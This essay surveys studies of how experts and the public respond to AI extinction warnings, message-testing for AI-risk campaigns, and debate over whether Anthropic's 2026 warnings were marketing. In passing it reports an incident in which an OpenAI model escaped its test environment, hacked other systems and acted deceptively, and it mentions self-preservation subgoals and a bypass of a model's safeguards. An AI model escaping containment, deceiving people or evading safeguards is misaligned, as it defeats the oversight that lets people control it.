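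Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after a short, randomly assigned reading. One group read Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. Others read an older essay by Bill Joy, mostly on the dangers of other technologies, or a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The baseline group read a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance, and responses to the vivid scenario were much the same as responses to the WIRED article.

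Most of these experts did not already know the arguments, so familiarity cannot explain why their views stayed the same. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. If unfamiliarity were all that mattered, the experts should have changed their views as the Harvard newcomers did. Field's explanation is that experts have a settled view of AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and they interpret a short text to fit that view. The written comments give this some support. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The experts' knowledge of the technology gave them objections that a member of the public would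 be less likely to have ready.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research, and suggests that their scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlations are modest (−0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated). They could also arise because people who worry about AI seek out this literature, and the sample included safety researchers. The readings were a small test of Field's suggestion, because they gave experts some of the arguments they lacked, and the experts' views hardly changed.

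But the study was small, so the small change it found does not show that experts can't be persuaded. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and 87 of the 111 participants got past the reading to the final part of the survey. If they were split evenly, there would be about 22 people for each text, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the average in the health research on fear appeals. The readings also took under five minutes, compared with an hour at Harvard.

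### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants in any of these studies may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. The earliest study, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, is clearly open to this problem. It is by Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of the danger, and reports on 500 American and Dutch participants who each read a news article or watched a video in December 2022. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. By a second measure, 40% became more aware of the risk, meaning that they newly listed AI among likely causes of extinction or moved it up their list. This share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. The study had no comparison group, and because participants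 estimated the chance of extinction both before and after, they almost certainly guessed its purpose.

The same group tested seven more news items on 350 Americans in April 2023 (*AI X-risk in the News*). Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points depending on the item, and rose most after an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The share of people who named AI when asked for three events that might cause human extinction also rose, from about 7% in December to about 12% in April. This rise cannot be due to guessing, because people answered before they saw anything. ChatGPT's success and the news coverage that followed probably account for some of it, although the first round included Dutch participants and the second did not.

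Another poll gives some idea of how noisy such answers are. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a deliberately informal study in which each person read one of eleven short arguments. Ten were real arguments that AI might threaten humanity. The eleventh had the same introduction, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated the music argument third most compelling. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates of the danger, ahead of two of the real arguments. Across the real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

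An earlier round of the same poll printed counterarguments beneath each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, and many of those who lowered them had called the argument fairly compelling. The reversal fits the suspicion that people respond to the apparent slant of what they have just read, but they may simply have found the counterarguments convincing. The Harvard audience also heard objections and still moved upwards, but Soares was there to answer each one.

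Hou and colleagues' results are harder to explain by compliance alone. Readers of the warnings lost confidence in safety testing, a change they seem unlikely to have reported out of politeness, and their views on who is to blame when AI causes harm did not shift. Still, nobody has measured how much of the change in any of these studies comes from participants guessing what researchers want. The gap between the Observatory's 6.8 points and AI Impacts' 1.3 can't be used to estimate this, because a news video is a stronger message than a few sentences on a screen. Researchers could get a better estimate by questioning people again weeks later, in a survey with no visible link to the first.

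### Whether the change lasts

The New York, Harvard and Observatory studies include no such follow-up, and Field did not run one either. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research to suggest that about half of an effect like the one it measured tends to persist. Newer evidence on persuasion in general suggests that less of the effect lasts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed an issue in writing with a skilled human persuader or an AI system, and researchers contacted them again after a median of 10 months. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the AI systems' effect from 12.9 to 1.9.

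If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded at those rates, between 0.4 and 1 point would remain after ten months, compared with 3.4 points if half persisted. Beliefs about AI could fade more slowly because AI stays in the news, or the next product launch could change them again. A survey taken minutes after a warning is therefore probably a poor guide to what the same person will think the following year.

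The only follow-up on AI risk itself involved researchers, and its result seems at odds with Field's. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to major conferences, for 40 to 60 minutes each about why advanced AI might be dangerous. Five to six months later, Gates contacted 86 of them again, and 82 replied. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The interviews plausibly achieved more than Field's readings because a long conversation can address an individual expert's objection, which a magazine excerpt can't.

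The 51% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The question, which Gates quotes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, asked whether there had been a lasting effect, yes or no, but not in which direction. A researcher who came away more convinced that the danger was imaginary could truthfully have said yes. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have said yes because they liked the interviewer. Gates saw a possible sign that the interviews had more lasting effects on researchers new to AI safety, as the Harvard results would predict, but thought it was hard to tell.

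There is even less evidence that a single exposure leads to action. None of the studies of articles and talks recorded what people did afterwards. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation on 1,200 Americans, measured only their support for policy, not their actions. Fear and a credible message mattered most for how dangerous people thought AI was, but conveying that regulation would work seemed even more important for increasing support for it. A warning that makes people think AI is more dangerous may therefore build less support for a proposed law than its author expects. In an experiment from the general research on persuasion, AI systems and professional canvassers asked people for real donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to give.

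Gates's follow-up did ask about action, and 15% of the researchers, or about a dozen people, said the interview had caused them to do something new in their work. These are self-reports from a small and unusual group who had each received up to an hour of individual attention. None of the dozen or so had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so stated interest would not have identified the people who later reported acting.

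## Extinction warnings compared with warnings about nearer harms

Some critics say extinction warnings distract people from harms already happening. Others, including people who think the danger of extinction is real, say the warnings fail to move the public to act. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that the warnings don't distract individual readers. The evidence on whether they lead people to act is weaker, because most tests recorded what people said rather than what they did.

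### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". (Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first diverts resources and legislators' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material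 and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Such talk is supposed to do this by increasing hype and investment and by making technology executives more prominent. A critic needs to show that each of these effects occurs, that extinction talk causes it, and that it distracts people. Investment did rise, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid development then gave people more reason to worry about extinction. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from current harms, but whether extinction warnings gave those executives their influence is a separate question.

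### Three experiments with news headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings distract readers from nearer harms. In 2024 they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. Nobody took part in more than one. All three were preregistered, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

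Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants in Study 1 then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines.

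| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
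| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some would appear to be confirmed by chance.

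The extinction headlines made an AI catastrophe seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, though only one rise is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, perceived impact in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no such fall in Study 3, a larger study in which each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind. Its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. If reading a few extinction headlines makes people take immediate harms less seriously, the effect therefore seems small.

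Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, even after reading about extinction. The likelihood question's ten-year limit contributes to the gap in likelihood, since someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 would give it a low rating. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, although a disaster that killed everyone would matter more than biased hiring software. Many participants probably used the impact scale loosely.

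Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further and rejects outright the claim that such discussion distracts from present problems.

The experiments don't settle whether extinction warnings distract people from nearer harms, partly because of how they measured concern. Participants rated immediate harms that the questionnaire listed. Someone who hasn't thought about facial recognition for months can still rate it as a serious problem when reminded of it, so the ratings measure what people believe better than how often they think about it. A comparison with people who read no headlines also can't detect what readers miss when an editor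 drops a story about facial recognition to make room for one about extinction.

### Journalists, legislators and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the Zurich results as evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract individuals from nearer harms, but treats whether they distract institutions as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

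Institutions' actions in 2023 give mixed evidence on whether extinction warnings drew attention away from nearer harms. At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle the wider social harms. But President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at almost the same time, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work that November.

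These examples make it implausible that attention to present harms collapsed. They can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows what legislators and foundations would have done without the extinction warnings.

### Which messages people find most compelling

Most of those who argue that extinction is a poor theme for moving people to act want action on catastrophic risks themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, for example, is by researchers at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

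Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages they might all rate highly if they saw them separately. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

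Of the six themes, jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, while those over 65 favoured children and jobs. A theme's score can depend heavily on the wording of its three messages. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

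The test measured which messages people preferred, without requiring them to sign or send anything. The scores were also only relative, so they show how the messages ranked but not whether any of them moved people. Focus groups gave another reason for caution about the winning theme. People cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

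A separate survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland looked for audiences who might act. The researchers asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements and used the answers to sort them into 20 segments. They recommend concentrating on two:

- "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. They are twice as likely as the average person to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their work.
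- "World Guardians" tend to be affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs and more about society, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

The researchers chose these segments partly because their members already vote, sign petitions or take part in civic life more than most people. That makes them sensible targets, but it doesn't show that a message about jobs or children would make them do more. An average ranking can also hide differences between segments, since the World Guardians' worries about AI include existential risks.

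### Why extinction might score badly

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for why extinction messages performed poorly. According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to their existing views, so they may dismiss a message that everyone will die. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which could make a scenario of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic. The self-reference effect is the tendency to engage with and remember information that relates to one's own life. Extinction messages may lack that connection because nobody has experienced a takeover by machines, whereas most people have had a job and many have children.

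Research on other subjects supports all three tendencies, but the message test did not examine any of them. The researchers acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential" and call for controlled studies. A direct test of the self-reference effect would compare two extinction messages that differ only in whether they relate the danger to the reader's own life.

The explanation that people avoid thinking about death fits the results least well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, yet they did better than those about existential risk. The researchers' own search data also fit this explanation poorly. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023 but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher after news reports of people who had killed themselves following conversations with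 chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until such reports appeared in August 2025. Stories about death can evidently attract a lot of interest when they are about identifiable people.

Disbelief would produce the same ranking even without these mechanisms. The Zurich participants thought existential harm much less likely than immediate harm. Across five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society and think it deserves far more resources. But the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Someone who thinks a disaster is terrible but improbable might reasonably find a warning about jobs more compelling.

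Another possible explanation is that people can see what to do about some nearer harms. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people in a randomised trial. It described the trial in the ZNetwork article *The data center fight is going global*. Environmental damage was the theme most strongly associated with willingness to act, jobs came much lower, and extinction came last. (The 2025 American test had no environmental theme.) Anger was the emotion most closely linked to action. According to the article, a data centre needs planning permission and a water permit, and residents can ask local officials to refuse them. In Witte's terms, residents have both a threat and a credible remedy. The trial did not isolate this explanation either, because the arguments differed in many other ways.

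*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives the trial's scores as 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs and 14 for extinction. The top score of 100 suggests that each theme was scored relative to the most successful one, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The essay also reports that over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is measured behaviour, but readers can't tell from the total which arguments led people to sign.

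The essay also contrasts a London march about extinction, which drew around 300 people in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the themes.

### What people did after a warning about jobs

If jobs are the best theme for a warning, a warning about jobs should lead people to act. The economists Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements from a fictitious politician, or none. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.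 Another statement was optimistic, and the third combined the two.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly change people's willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered it by about 3 points. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, the statements' effects on policy views had disappeared.

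Almost 43% of the experiment's participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did. Some of this gap may be due to inconvenience, because the link appeared only on the survey's last screen. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the pessimistic statement affected actual signing.

A warning about jobs can thus increase support for a policy without detectably increasing willingness to act. The experiment did not include an extinction warning, so it can't show which theme would have led to more signatures. But it does show why the 2025 test's ranking of messages is a poor guide to how many people would sign anything.

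### Arguments that failed and what replaced them

The research company Engagious revised its messages between two rounds of testing. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

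In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

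The claim that AI makes people "dumber" also failed to persuade participants, because those who used AI did not think it had done this to them. "AI is dehumanizing" was much more persuasive. An opposing script about AI's benefits was also unpersuasive, because participants doubted that AI would bring dramatic gains in health, food production and the economy.

Engagious recommends beginning with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, then future catastrophes, and finally specific government measures. This sequence still includes the possibility that AI by itself could threaten humanity, but it first gives listeners a reason to believe it and then offers measures to support. Even so, some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently or that companies would obey them, and some conservative men doubted that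 China would accept similar limits.

The improvement between rounds is weak evidence for the effect of any single change. The August script added both the incident and an acknowledgement that the dangers sounded like science fiction. The two rounds may have had different participants, and the published summary does not give their number. The executives' warnings failed among conservatives, which is suggestive, but the cause could be dislike of those three men, distrust of AI companies or a general preference for examples over testimony.

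The four tests of messages used very different measures of whether people were ready to act:

| Test | Who ran it | Who paid | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025 | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and Centre for Future Generations | No funder named | Choice of the most and least compelling messages |
| Social Change Lab, 2026 | Social Change Lab | Funders of the trial not named | Stated willingness to act, plus total petition signatures |
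| Battiston and colleagues | Academic economists | Mainly the Province of Bolzano in Italy | Stated willingness to sign, plus total petition signatures |
| Engagious, 2026 | Engagious | No client named | Reactions and comments in focus groups |

*How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab's request on Manifund for money to run such experiments, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent supporters. That fund has directed more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so it has an interest in the finding that environmental arguments work best. Preregistration and random assignment limit how much this could affect the results, but a replication by researchers with other funders would be useful.

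### Why the findings are compatible

Extinction headlines can raise concern in one experiment even though extinction messages come last in another, because people can become more worried about extinction and still find a nearer danger more pressing. Suppose a father rates the danger to his job at 7 out of 10 and the danger of extinction at 3. After reading several extinction headlines, he raises his extinction rating to 3.3 and leaves his job rating at 7, much as Hoes and Gilardi would predict. Asked the next day which message would make him sign a petition, he still picks the one about jobs.

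With ratings, people can score both immediate and existential harms highly, so concern about one need not reduce concern about the other. Maximum difference scaling makes people choose between messages, so one can gain only if another loses. A campaigner with room for one message on a leaflet faces the same choice, even if an extinction message would not reduce readers' concern about jobs.

A message can spread widely even if few people would sign a petition because of it. An extinction warning drew wide attention in September 2026. Most of these tests paid or invited people to consider messages, so they provide little evidence about which ones people would notice or share on their own.

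Campaigners whose main concern is extinction need to know whether a campaign about nearer harms would also reduce that larger danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that it could, because safety testing, independent audits and legal liability would help with both. Engagious found some support for this approach. Its participants favoured six policies, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But the researchers who ran the 2025 test warn that such a campaign could stall after winning a narrow measure. For example, an age limit on chatbots might satisfy many worried parents, but it would not stop a dangerous model from escaping a company's control.

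## Company warnings read as marketing or habitual pessimism

Researchers wrote most of the messages in those experiments, so participants had little reason to ask what the speaker stood to gain. People often do ask this about warnings in the news, because several of the best-known come from companies that build AI. Anthropic issued two in the spring and early summer of 2026, and critics attributed both to marketing or habitual pessimism.

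### Two announcements from Anthropic

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected less careful developers to reach the same ability soon, with possibly severe consequences for economies and national security. It therefore gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

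The second warning, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, came out on 4 June and looked further ahead, to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. The company described three possible futures: progress might stall, AI might do most of the development work while people set the direction, or AI might build its successors without people. In the last case, small faults in today's models could compound across generations until people lost control. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and expected to join one if other leading developers did so verifiably.

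One document concerned cyberattacks and came with a remedy that was already under way. The other concerned loss of control, and its remedy depended on an agreement that rivals had not reached. Neither is an extinction warning in the strict sense.

The June warning came a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for an initial public offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the timing led some observers to suspect hype, since Anthropic had just reached a valuation of $965 billion. Within days the company also publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards.

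### How critics read them

Some outsiders took the warnings largely at face value. The software developer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and the restricted release reasonable, and the Council on Foreign Relations treated the June document as a significant report. Cybersecurity specialists disagreed about Mythos. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that many of his colleagues saw the model as more of the same. Neither he nor Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, denied that the model was a significant advance.

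In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport was much harsher about the June document. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling" and considers it morally indefensible, partly because of the anxiety it causes.

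In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune, Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning in September and had insisted that the warnings were not a marketing stunt.

This suspicion predates both announcements. In 2023 the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote of OpenAI, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, that "the paranoia is the marketing". She compared it with the alarm over disinformation on social media, which suggested to advertisers that Facebook could persuade anyone of anything. Criticism that helps promote a technology by exaggerating its power is called criti-hype. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), the writer Ioan Marc Jones applies the term to the warnings from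 Anthropic's staff.

These critics give several reasons for doubting a warning, often without distinguishing between them. They say that the speaker profits from the warning, belongs to a group that always issues such warnings, has raised false alarms before, or is still building the technology in question. Each reason supports a different conclusion, and some have little to do with whether the danger is real.

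### How much a warning should change someone's mind

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is real, and then hears a warning from one of two speakers.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after silence |
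|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns in almost any case | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Rarely warns | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 34% | 3.7% |

These figures can be worked out from a hypothetical 10,000 possible dangers, of which 500 are real. The habitual speaker warns about 450 of the real ones and 7,600 of the others, so only 450 of 8,050 warnings (5.6%) are right. The reticent speaker warns about 150 of the real ones and 285 of the others, so 150 of 435 warnings (34%) are right. The reticent speaker misses most of the real dangers, but that speaker's warnings are about six times as likely to be right.

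Silence from the habitual speaker is more informative than a warning, since it roughly halves the listener's estimate of the danger. A listener who discounts the source can be justified in ignoring a company's warning, but ignoring it leaves their estimate unchanged. The warning would be a reason to lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

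Nobody knows the true probabilities for Anthropic or any other company. As the example shows, the critics have to establish that the company would have said much the same thing if the danger were not real.

### The speaker profits

Serazio's version of the profit argument is that a warning can work as an advertisement even if the speaker is sincere. A company that wants a trillion-dollar valuation needs investors to believe that its product is extraordinarily powerful, and a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. This argument is hard to answer because it doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

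The AI researcher Andrew Ng listed other incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an essay published in The Batch during California's debate over an earlier AI safety bill. He wrote that alarm brings cheap publicity, lets a company present itself as the safe alternative, and can persuade governments to burden its competitors. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of the last of these, known as regulatory capture, which the company denies. Ng cautions that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

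A company can sincerely believe its warnings and still be biased, because people readily believe what suits them. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic believes its safety claims, including those that suit its business. For example, when Anthropic released Fable, it announced that it would keep all customers' data for 30 days and cited safety as the reason. Thompson thinks such data is commercially valuable and expects the company to train on it eventually.

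The main reply to the claim that warnings are marketing is that they cost the companies money. The newsletter Big Technology argued in September 2026 that warnings invite hearings and pauses just when AI companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations, and would therefore be "a massive failure" as marketing. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), several heads of AI companies said privately that they feared a movement to ban AI. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor for the companies' share offerings, telling investors that the products might cause civilisation to collapse.

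In June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, access to its two newest models, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic concluded that it had to switch both models off for everyone. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

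The June order is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted on a newly discovered way around Fable's safeguards, and the administration was already in a dispute with the company over military use of its models. A warning meant as marketing can also backfire, so harm that the company did not foresee is no evidence of its motive. To judge whether a warning was self-serving, listeners need to know what the company expected when it gave the warning.

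The executives' later conduct is mixed evidence of whether they expected warnings to attract investors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Dario Amodei had softened his predictions of mass job losses, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar change, as both companies prepared to sell shares. If alarm reliably attracted investors, one would expect more of it before a share sale. But Anthropic published its June warning days after filing for one. Investors evidently tolerated the Mythos warning, since Anthropic's $965 billion valuation came within two months of that announcement. Nobody can say whether they would have valued the company more or less highly without it.

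Withholding Mythos also cost Anthropic commercially, but probably less than it sounds. Of the $104 million Anthropic committed to the project, $100 million was credit for using its own model and $4 million was cash donations. It planned to charge participants once the credit ran out. Martin observed of the wider reaction to Mythos that organisations rarely suffer commercially by predicting disaster.

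### The speaker always says this

People who already expected Anthropic to warn about AI before it built Mythos have little to learn when it does. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Thompson describes a company that attracts researchers who want both to build the technology and to be the people who worry about it. Ng adds that speakers who get attention for a mild warning may give stronger ones, and then feel bound to stay consistent. The case for reading the company's warnings as predictable pessimism is that a workforce selected and rewarded in this way would produce them whatever the latest model could do.

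It also means that ten warnings may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. If ten habitual speakers like the one in the table had each reached their view independently, their warnings would raise a 5% estimate to about 15%. If all ten were repeating a belief picked up from one another, the estimate would rise only to 5.6%, the same as after one warning. Colleagues at one company presumably fall somewhere between.

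But a group may keep giving the same warning because it has good reasons to. When a seismologist has warned about the same fault for 30 years, her latest interview adds little new evidence, but her original case is as strong as it ever was. A listener who has never looked at her measurements can't dismiss them because she is predictable. People who become convinced of a danger also tend to seek out others who are working on it, so we would expect agreement within a group whether or not the group was right.

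Predictability also depends on how specific the claim is. Anyone would expect Anthropic to say that AI could be dangerous, but its April announcement that a model was too dangerous to sell was much less predictable. According to Scientific American, no major developer had said that about a model since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. The announcement therefore deserved more weight than another general warning would have.

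Sceptics can be predictable as well. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, reminds readers that he had told them not to panic. Anyone who knows his views could have predicted this, so his dismissal alone is as uninformative as Anthropic's alarm. His arguments about the company's record need separate assessment.

### Earlier alarms did not come true

Marcus describes that record as "scare, hype, release". In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, but later released it. Several people behind that decision now run Anthropic, including Amodei and Jack Clark, a co-author of the June document. In April 2026 Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and two months later it was selling a version to the public.

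In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram relays an example from Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia. In 1995, critics of SATAN, a tool that scanned computer networks for weaknesses, compared its release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old, but the disasters they predicted did not happen. Ingram also adapts the fable of the boy who cried wolf, giving the boy a financial motive because he is trying to sell shares in "Wolf Inc."

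A poor record is a legitimate reason for doubt. Every false alarm suggests that the speaker warns even when there is no danger, which lowers the likelihood ratio of the next warning. But the examples have to be false alarms, and several of these are not clear cases:

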